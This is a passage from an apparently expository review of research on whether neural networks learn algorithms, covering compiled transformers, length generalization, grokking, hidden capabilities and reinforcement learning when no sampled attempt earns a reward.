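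### Algorithms written directly into the weights

Bai and colleagues had to train their network successfully to show that it could hold the algorithm, but neural compilation can show this without training. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. The programmer chooses a set of variables for every position in the input, and the compiler reserves part of the network's internal state for each variable. Attention heads copy variables between positions, and the rest of each layer applies if-then rules that update the variables.

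One of the programs checks whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit, and the first position counts as finished. In each layer, the next position combines its bit with its left-hand neighbour's result and becomes finished too. For the string 1, 0, 1, the results are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. The compiled network made no errors, and neither did those for adding numbers of up to 50 digits and for SCAN, a test that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

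Shaw and colleagues trained several transformers on bit strings and their correct outputs. The trained networks, including those with enough layers for the step-by-step program, behaved as if they counted all the ones at once and had learned separately which totals were even. They therefore failed on strings with more ones than any in training. The counting method needs 31 rules, compared with seven for the step-by-step program, but it needs fewer layers.

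Shaw and colleagues then trained on execution traces, which record every variable before and after each step of the program. With traces, a network learned the step-by-step program and applied it correctly to longer strings, as long as the program located neighbours by relative position. When the program used absolute position numbers, the network had no information about positions beyond those in training. This was an easier test than ordinary training, because they compiled the attention weights and trained only the part that applies the rules. They also prove that, even with traces, if the training examples never depend on some rule or condition, some of the weights can change freely without affecting any prediction on those examples.

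Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled algorithms into graph networks, in which each node updates its state using information from its neighbours. Their version of Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, needs only about 500 weights. Each node keeps four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on the path and its own label. Attention selects the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance.

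They also used data to train networks of this size from 1,024 random starting points. With the compiled version's design changes, the average score was 74% and the best was 89%, although the compiled weights solve the task exactly. When they continued training from those weights, average accuracy fell to a little over 80% and varied widely with the order of the data.

Training with traces did not help in Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments. Larger networks trained on Bellman–Ford averaged 87% accuracy with traces and 90% without them, and results were similar for breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level. Networks trained with traces predicted the early steps well but soon diverged from the algorithm, even when their final answers were good. On depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, networks scored about 12% on graphs larger than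 those in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati did not compile that algorithm, so the low score is weaker evidence of a gap between what networks can express and what they can learn.

### Hidden steps

A network can also take intermediate steps without writing them down. In latent reasoning, it feeds its internal state back in as the next input several times before it answers. Nobody has to specify what these hidden steps contain, so training with outcome supervision might in principle produce useful ones.

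Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-2 on grade-school word problems in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. Ordinary training on answers gave 18.7% accuracy. Two versions with hidden steps, also trained only on answers, scored 9.8% and 18.3%, so the extra computation brought no benefit. Training on written steps gave 43.1%. They measured the gradient at each hidden step and found that most of the training signal reached the first step and little reached the later ones.

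The hidden steps became useful when training included information about the written ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced written steps with hidden ones in stages, and kept training on the written steps that remained, accuracy rose to 31.2%. It reached 39.1% when a decoder also had to be able to reconstruct each replaced step from its hidden state. Accuracy never exceeded 18.7% when they added hidden steps in stages but trained only on the answers.

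Easier problems can replace this information. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to tell which of two nodes in a graph was reachable from a starting node. They began with nodes two links away, then increased the distance one link at a time, giving the network one more hidden step with each increase. They made each increase only after accuracy exceeded 90% in five consecutive checks.

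This network, which used both hidden steps and the curriculum, reached 99.9% accuracy with answers as the only feedback. Accuracy was 47.8% without the curriculum and 49.0% without hidden steps, about the same as guessing (50%). Training on the written shortest path gave only 63.5%, so training on a written solution does not always work best.

This result is consistent with Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem that easy cases make outcome supervision work. The training still required outside knowledge, because the researchers had to know how far away each target was and set questions with nearer targets on the same graphs. That is simple for a generated puzzle but harder for word problems, where the number of steps is not always obvious.

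### A different layout for multiplication

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' explanation. Wei argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from writing the numbers as a line of text and giving them to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Long multiplication on paper uses a two-dimensional layout, and each step involves only neighbouring digits.

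Wei's network multiplies two binary numbers using a grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At every step, the network applies the same rule to each cell and its immediate neighbours. The products move diagonally into one column, where the carries pass from row to row until nothing changes. The rule has only 321 adjustable weights. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it then multiplied every test pair correctly at lengths of up to 4,096 bits.

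This is strong evidence that difficulty depends on the representation and the architecture as well as the task, so a failure on digit strings does not show that neural networks in general struggle with multiplication. But part of the multiplication is already done in the grid, which contains the product of every pair of bits, each placed where the diagonal movement will bring it to the right column. Bai and colleagues' failed network never learned to select and combine the right pairs.

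Each of Wei's training examples was an intermediate state of the grid, labeled with the correct next state, so Wei did not train on answers either. This is a very direct form of process supervision, so the experiment does not show that a better layout would let a network discover multiplication from answers alone. Satariyan and colleagues' experiment with spaced digits is better evidence for that, because their network received no intermediate labels.

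Wei gave the same layout and training to a transformer with 6,625 weights. It learned to predict single steps perfectly, but on numbers longer than those in training, it failed when it had to apply the step repeatedly to its own results. According to Wei, attention spreads differently over a larger grid, so what the transformer learned on small grids no longer holds.

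## Length generalization and grokking

Wei's transformer learned each step of a multiplication perfectly but failed on numbers longer than those in training. Many networks fail this way on tasks where one rule covers every length. Length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any in training, is therefore a stricter test of whether a network has learned a procedure than accuracy on new problems of familiar length.

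On parity, for example, the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on answers behaved as if they had learned a list of which totals of 1s are even, instead of the rule that works at any length, which is to start with "even" and switch at every 1. If no training string has more than 30 bits, the list has no entry for 31 1s. The list and the rule give identical answers on the short training strings, so outcome supervision can't favour either.

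In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from random weights on several tasks of this kind and tested them on longer inputs.

| Task | Longest training inputs | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 50 | 100 | Nearly perfect |
| Name the most common symbol | 10 | 60 | Median accuracy 50% |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | 40 | 50 | Perfect |
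| Parity, answer only | Various | 5 or more tokens longer | No better than chance |
| Addition, ordinary format | Various | 5 or more tokens longer | No better than chance |
| Addition, digits reversed and labeled | More than 40 | 50 | Most runs perfect |
| Parity, written steps and labels | More than 35 | 50 | Most runs perfect |

Models generalize to twice the training length on some tasks but fail just past the training length on others, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The last two rows show that changing the format can turn failure into success on the same task.

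### Programs that work at every length

Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture to explain this pattern. RASP is a programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. A program can apply the same function at every position or gather information from earlier positions, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L leaves out operations that seem hard to learn, mainly arithmetic on position numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't calculate the midpoint of the input.

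According to the conjecture, a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data. This variety matters in practice, because networks trained on counting problems of only one length did not generalize at all.

Copying a string illustrates the first condition. If no symbol in the original repeats, the network can look up its last written symbol in the original and write the one that follows. When the string is made from only two symbols, each appears many times, so the network has to keep track of its exact position, and copying fails on strings longer than those it was trained on.

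Addition is difficult because the network has to match up digits by position and, in the usual order, write the leading digit before it has worked out the carries. In 381 + 619 = 1000, for example, a carry runs through every column. Zhou and colleagues put the same label before digits in the same position and had the network write the answer starting with the units digit. It then added 50-digit numbers correctly in most runs, even when the carry ran the whole length. When the network had the labels but wrote the answer in the usual order, it failed on these long carries, though training on more examples of them helped.

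The conjecture describes a regularity but does not explain how training finds the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together until one starts to reduce the error. RASP-L also had no full formal definition, so a failure to find a program could simply mean that nobody had looked hard enough.

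*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem with a related language called C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, a program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting each letter and comparing the two counts. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with the limited position information described below.

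They also prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each length n, this learner picks nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be picked, and each wrong one fails on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all the failures, only correct algorithms remain, so the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. The guarantee covers every task with a C-RASP program. However, real training uses only a sample of inputs and does not search for the simplest network. The theorem also does not give the length at which success begins.

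Even so, the theory predicted the experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, chose the training settings using inputs of up to 100, and tested on inputs of 101 to 150. Seventeen of their tasks required recognizing patterns in strings. A machine with a few internal states can solve any of these, but C-RASP programs exist for only 13. The transformers generalized on those 13 and failed on the other four. One of the four is to decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b, which is easy to do by reading from left to right.

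The transformers the theorem covers can't copy arbitrary strings, for a related reason. If we split an input of N symbols in half, such a transformer can pass only about C log N bits from the first half to the second, for some constant C. That is enough for a few counts, since a count up to 1,000 takes ten bits, but copying an arbitrary 1,000-bit string requires passing all 1,000 bits.

### How many examples it takes

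Limited versions of parity seemed to contradict the theory. Suppose a string counts as correct if its number of a's is even and no greater than 50. A C-RASP program can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, but in experiments they fail to do so.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the answer lies in the number of examples needed. It proves that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, this number is at most exponential in the size of the program. The program for limited parity grows in proportion to k, the largest allowed total, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's only needs to store k, which takes about log k bits, so its bound is a modest power of k. Transformers generalize almost perfectly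 on this second task.

This upper bound fits the experiments but doesn't prove that limited parity needs so many examples. Far fewer might be enough. The bound is still useful for distinguishing between two tasks that both have a program, because a program can be correct at every length and still be so long that ordinary training is unlikely to find it.

### Positions and written steps

Transformers read all positions in parallel, so they usually get a signal that marks the order of the symbols. One common method gives each position its own learned vector, but training on short inputs leaves the later vectors untrained. Zhou et al. and Huang et al. both avoided this problem by placing short training examples at random points in a longer window. Every vector then received some training, but the failures on parity and copying remained.

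The position signal can still determine whether a task is learnable. In a string of only a's, the position of the last one shows whether their number is even, so a signal that repeats every two positions is enough. Without position vectors, C-RASP has no program for this task. If the string also contains b's, the position no longer gives the answer and parity is hard again. Huang and colleagues found that networks without position vectors generalized wherever there was a program that used no position information.

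In the written format that Zhou and colleagues used for parity, each bit has a label. The network writes whether the number of 1s so far is even (+) or odd (−), then the label of the next 1, and so on. For 00110, with bits labeled a to e, it writes "+ c − d +". Written steps can also lower accuracy on longer inputs. This happened when the network had to name the most common symbol, because the steps required a more complicated program than the answer did.

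Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found a way to write out parity without labels in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. The network alternates between E (even) and O (odd), starting with E, and stops when it has written one more letter than the number of ones. For 1101 it writes E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. At each step it only has to compare two counts, which C-RASP allows. Networks trained on this format at lengths up to 30 stayed accurate at length 60, while networks trained on a more ordinary format did not. These results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what the format makes possible rather than what a typical run achieves.

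In principle, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation. But Kraus and colleagues also prove that if it uses a fixed set of symbols, the known guarantee of length generalization covers only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, which are roughly the problems a transformer can solve without writing steps. This limit disappears if each position gets a unique label and the supply of labels grows with the input. On a task that required tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, labels let networks trained on lengths up to 30 generalize to about 1.7 times that length.

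Labels also helped pretrained language models. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, five worked examples in the prompt. Adding numbers as labels generally improved accuracy on the object-tracking task and on evaluating logical formulas, especially for longer problems. Without labels, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a low score with worked examples may reflect poorly formatted examples rather than the limit of what the model can do.

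Another approach changes the network instead of the text. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) passes the input through the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer problems. Training scored only the final answer, and the networks generalized better than ordinary ones on copying, parity and addition. Like the hidden steps that Gatmiry and colleagues used, this method requires knowing how the number of steps grows with the problem's length.

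### Training problems that are too hard

In Ran-Milo and colleagues' work, problems that started far from the answer didn't help because the rewards carried almost no information. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that hard problems can also do harm by leading the model to learn a shortcut.

In Ye and colleagues' task, a network must decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path joins them. The network starts with the direct links. Each attention layer can chain together three stretches of path already found, which triples the distance the network can cover to 3 links after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. In matrix terms, if A records the links (and links each node to itself), one layer can compute A³ and the next A⁹. A graph's diameter here is the greatest distance between any two nodes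 that are joined by a path. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L, and that no setting of nonnegative weights solves every graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

In the first experiment, an ordinary two-layer transformer was trained on random 20-node graphs in which any two nodes had an 8% chance of being linked. It solved nearly all new random graphs of the same kind, but it got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine links apart, so a two-layer network should be able to handle them.

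The network had partly learned to predict a path between any two nodes that each had many links. This shortcut usually works on random graphs, but it fails on graphs made of two separate clusters in which every node is well connected. Ye and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training graphs beyond the 3^L limit. On those graphs, the correct algorithm can't connect the most distant pairs, so training strengthens anything that makes the network more likely to predict a path between them, including the shortcut. On graphs within the limit, the algorithm already finds every path and the shortcut only adds false paths between disconnected parts, so training suppresses it.

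Removing the graphs with diameters over 9 from the training set let the same two-layer transformer solve the two-chain graphs. The best training set included diameters right up to the network's limit. A small share of larger graphs did little harm, but training only on very easy graphs did not work well either. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3, did not generalize to longer paths when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2.

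The proof about training assumes a simplified network with non-negative weights of a particular symmetrical form, though experiments with ordinary transformers agree with it. Two evaluators could have reached opposite conclusions about the first network, one from its near-perfect score on random graphs and the other from its failure on chains. Neither could have told from those scores that the same network could learn the full algorithm from a subset of the same data.

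### Learning long after memorizing

A network can also look stuck at one point in training and succeed later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used the term for a sudden rise in performance on new problems long after a network has fitted its training data.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which has remainder 1. Every number was a separate symbol, so the network had no digits to work with. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible division equations, and the network trained on half of them. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 updates, and it came close to perfect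 only near one million.

Anyone who tested the network after 50,000 updates would have concluded that it had only memorized the training set and would never generalize. That conclusion would have held for another operation, x³ + xy² + y, on which the network did not generalize within 100,000 updates even when it trained on 95% of the equations. A flat test score therefore does not show whether a network will generalize with more training.

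Power and colleagues set up the division experiment to emphasize how late generalization can begin, so its delay is an extreme case. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point from the training set raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so removing five would multiply it by between five and eight. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to the training method.

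### What changes inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns during the flat stretch. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data.

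The finished network adds by rotation, much as the hands of a clock do. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and compares the result with the angle for every possible answer. The score for answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. One value of k would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, hardly less than the right one. With all five values weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer about 1.4.

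Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

Nanda and colleagues then measured progress at earlier checkpoints in two ways. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain, and excluded loss is its error without them. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. They divide training into three phases: the network memorizes the training pairs, then builds the rotation mechanism, and finally weight decay removes the remaining memorization. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase, after the network has already built the mechanism.

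Accuracy lags because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose that, for some unseen pair, leftover memorization favours a wrong answer by 4 points, while the rotation mechanism favours the right answer by 1 point at one checkpoint, 2 at the next and 3 at the one after. The network is wrong all three times, even though the mechanism has tripled in strength. The answer changes only when the mechanism outweighs the leftover memorization, either because the mechanism has strengthened or because the memorization has weakened. If many pairs cross this threshold at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

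Such measures are better at explaining a jump than at predicting one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, points out that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated restricted loss without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using.

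Researchers have also tried to explain why the general solution arrives so late. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a network at first behaves as if it could only reweight the features it started with. They prove that a broad class of models with this limit can't do modular addition well unless they are trained on at least a fixed fraction of all possible pairs. The networks in their experiments stopped behaving this way only after fitting the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between reducing the error and weight decay. Unlike in Nanda and colleagues' account, test accuracy approaches 100% while the network is still reducing its error, and weight decay dominates afterwards.

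Whether a network on the plateau has a hidden skill depends on the checkpoint. Early on, it has only memorized the training data. Later, restricted loss falls while test accuracy is still low, so deleting the right parts of the network would uncover a better method than its answers suggest, but this requires knowing the finished algorithm. Like the small multiplication networks, this one also can't read instructions. Grokking is therefore good evidence that more training can produce a skill, but weak evidence that a model which fails today could follow instructions.

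### Delayed learning in language models

The models in these experiments train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, whereas a language model in pretraining sees most of its text only once or a few times. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and checked whether it had appeared in a given stretch of the pretraining text. They treated pairs whose phrase had appeared as training examples and the rest as new ones.

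Generalization to the new pairs came late on all five points of grammar tested. This extends the pattern beyond artificial arithmetic, but it doesn't show that multi-step skills appear in the same way, because agreement between a subject and its verb is a single choice. Sudden jumps during reinforcement learning are also a separate matter, because there the model generates the attempts it trains on.

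### Skills that prompts do not yet reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence that a skill can exist before ordinary prompts can bring it out. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data. The prompts specified size and colour as numbers.

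With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 updates, while others never did. Park and colleagues tried two other methods on earlier checkpoints. One added or subtracted the internal component for a feature, such as blueness, as the network generated a picture. The other exaggerated the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 updates.

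Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier checkpoints. The modified checkpoints produced the right pictures from roughly the point in training where the other two methods began to work. This suggests that the network could already combine size and colour by then, and that later training mostly taught it to connect the prompt to that ability.

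In a test with photographs of faces, the generator still did not produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt after two million updates, but it did when the researchers changed its internal state. Anyone who waited for the skill to appear in normal use would have missed it.

Park and colleagues distinguish their finding from grokking. They tested combinations outside the training data rather than new examples of the same kind, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly even inside the network, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw a gradual build-up. Park and colleagues' finding is also closer to the question of what elicitation can reveal, because exaggerating a prompt requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But combining two features of a picture is much simpler than carrying out a long procedure, and most of the evidence comes from artificial images. None of the methods could get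 the network to produce small blue circles before about 6,000 updates.

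## Reinforcement learning when no attempt succeeds

In the chain task that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, even a model that guessed earned plenty of rewards. But on a hard mathematics problem or programming puzzle, guesses almost never succeed, so a model may make many attempts and earn no reward.

Researchers often train language models on such problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of G attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, write the advantage of attempt i as

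A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, s is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weights then move in the direction

sum over all attempts of A_i × ∇log P(attempt i)

where ∇log P(attempt i) is the change in the weights that makes attempt i more likely. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

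| Correct attempts | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and so is the whole sum. This problem's rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update, whatever the attempts contained, though other problems in the same batch may still change the weights.

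If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is close to Gp when p is small. With p = 0.001 and groups of eight, only about one group in 125 produces an update. Liao and colleagues describe the stall as a problem of finite sampling, since the true gradient need not be zero. But the true gradient is weak when p is small, because it equals p times the average of ∇log P over the successful attempts.

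The share of problems on which no attempt succeeds depends on the model. Liao and colleagues found that in ordinary GRPO runs, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never solved 40.2% of its training problems, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had much more mathematical training.

### Adding easier problems

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the stall with a path-finding puzzle on star graphs, which have a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the links and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model has to write the path between them. The degree is the number of branches, and the path length is the number of nodes on each path.

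Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, never earned a reward when trained on graphs of degree 10 and path length 10. A model that chose a branch at random and traced it correctly would succeed one time in ten. Its complete failure therefore suggests that it could not reliably trace a long branch, whether or not it knew how to search several.

Four training methods all stayed at a success rate of zero on the larger graphs. The first was Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by s, run with groups of five attempts. The second, VinePPO, scores each step by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by finishing the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after. The third, Progress Rewards, does much the same but uses a different model to finish the attempts. The fourth, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to get at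 least one success in a group, which should encourage it to vary its attempts. All four solved graphs of degree 3 and path length 3, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, so programming errors probably didn't cause the failures on larger graphs.

Progress Rewards scores each step, as process supervision does, but it derives those scores entirely from final outcomes. If no attempt succeeds, whether it starts before or after a step, that step's score is 0 − 0. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried the method with better finishers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half the steps or more then received a non-zero score, but the trained model still solved nothing and often lapsed into repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the finishers worked too differently from the model in training.

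Changing the training data solved the problem. When half the training graphs were smaller, with degree 5 and path length 5, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs too. The finisher that solved about 65% of the large graphs had trained only on these smaller ones, so much of the skill carried over without any reward on a hard case.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. After training with graphs of degree 2 and path length 5, the model often tried just two branches and then answered, which is enough when there are only two. With degree 5 and path length 2, it could read the answer straight from the list of links, so it had no need to backtrack in training and showed no sign of doing so on larger graphs. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

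These results would be difficult to predict from the success rate on each kind of graph alone. However, the model also learned the hard graphs from an equal mixture of all four kinds, so nobody had to pick the useful kind in advance. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one puzzle and one small model, and they leave open whether the same approach works for mathematics or programming, where it is harder to create simpler problems that require the same method.

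### Giving partial credit

A program can pass some of its tests and fail others, so it can earn partial reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) uses this kind of reward on DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with a small new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions written in it during pretraining. The prompt explains the language, but the model has to devise the strategy.

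In one family of these problems, called HAS, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as the formula predicts.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests that its program passed. The score rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit can favour the wrong programs, because a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejecting is correct.

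Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the test problems.

Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an average of about 0.8 of the 48 problems will have a successful attempt, and if one in 100 succeeds, about seven will. Each improvement gives the model more problems to learn from, so progress speeds up. This feedback could by itself cause a long plateau followed by a jump. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but this model had been failing even on its training problems, unlike the networks that Power and colleagues studied.

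Easier problems can serve as a warm-up in place of partial credit. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost mastered HAS after training on the family that required programs to recognize patterns of colours. The other family treated the colours as binary digits and required programs to compare numbers, and after training on it the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. As with the star graphs, the easier problems had to involve some of the same operations as the hard ones.

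Neither a warm-up nor longer training guarantees success. On a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, while the rate of full solutions stayed at zero.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning extends, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on six kinds of simulation, such as ones with a rotating or a moving container. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds it had only seen separately, up from almost none before training. Memorized answers can't easily explain that improvement. But the model solved fewer than 10% of the hardest versions, and close to none of the problems that needed a different idea, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly.

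### Starting from part of a solution

When no suitable easy problems exist, training can give the model the opening of a correct solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems with human-written solutions. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which Qwen3-4B-Instruct could reach the right answer at least once. Half the training prompts then contained the problem, this opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the other half contained only the problem.

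POPE trains the model only on its own continuations, with the usual reward for the final answer. Unlike fine-tuning on demonstrations, it never trains the model to reproduce the human text. The opening gets the model to a point where some continuations succeed, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

Qu and colleagues selected problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. The table gives success rates on these problems after training, measured without any help in the prompt. Before training, pass@1 was 0.6% and pass@16 was 7.4%.

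| Training problems | Ordinary training: pass@1 | Ordinary training: pass@16 | POPE: pass@1 | POPE: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made considerable progress when the model trained on the hard problems alone, so POPE's advantage there is moderate. The advantage is much larger when many easy problems are mixed in. These results are on problems the model trained on, so new problems are a better test of general skill. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, training on the hard set raised pass@1 from 29.1% to 31.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 37.8% with POPE.

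Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps even when the opening is missing because the model first learns to finish the problem from a promising intermediate point. An unaided attempt then only has to reach a similar point, since the model already knows how to continue from there. Reasoning models also tend to go back over earlier steps, so while working from the opening they practise some of the steps it covers.

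They tested this explanation by changing the instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing anything in the opening. The model then did better on problems with an opening but worse on problems without one, as we would expect if the skill transfers because the model goes back over the early steps.

Fine-tuning on the full human solutions worked badly. Pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and scores on both competition benchmarks fell below those of the untrained model. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons.

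### Why easy problems helped in one case and hurt in another

Adding easy problems made training work on star graphs, but it lowered pass@1 on Qu and colleagues' hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. They attribute the drop to ray interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns rewards instead of the rest.

The two results are compatible if we consider what the problems have in common. A small star graph requires the same search as a large one, whereas two mathematics problems may share no method. Qu and colleagues examined this in a small experiment with one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one far more than a related easy problem with a similar success rate. Sun and colleagues' two intermediate families show the same dependence on shared structure. Easy problems can still help in a mathematical mixture, where adding 1,000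 of them raised pass@1 on AIME 2025, a somewhat easier competition, from 49.6% to 61.9%.

### Hints that the model writes itself

Liao and colleagues use a short plan as the hint, instead of a piece of the solution. The model writes the plan from a reference solution, and during training they add it to the prompt only when every attempt without it has failed. The model gets no hints at test time. This method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points over ordinary GRPO for three models, but training took 2.3 times as long for the one model they timed.

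They also work out that a hint should give each attempt a 50% chance of success, because a group is then most likely to contain both successes and failures. A hint that gives the answer away is as useless as one that gives no help, because the advantages are zero when all eight attempts succeed, just as they are when all eight fail.

Even a hint that produces a mixed group may teach the model nothing it can use alone. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a suggestion to try factoring an expression with a hint that states the factors. They measure the difference with a quantity called hint reliance, ρ. For each correct attempt made with the hint, they take the logarithm of its probability with the hint and subtract the logarithm of its probability without it, and ρ is the average. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without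 it, they prove that

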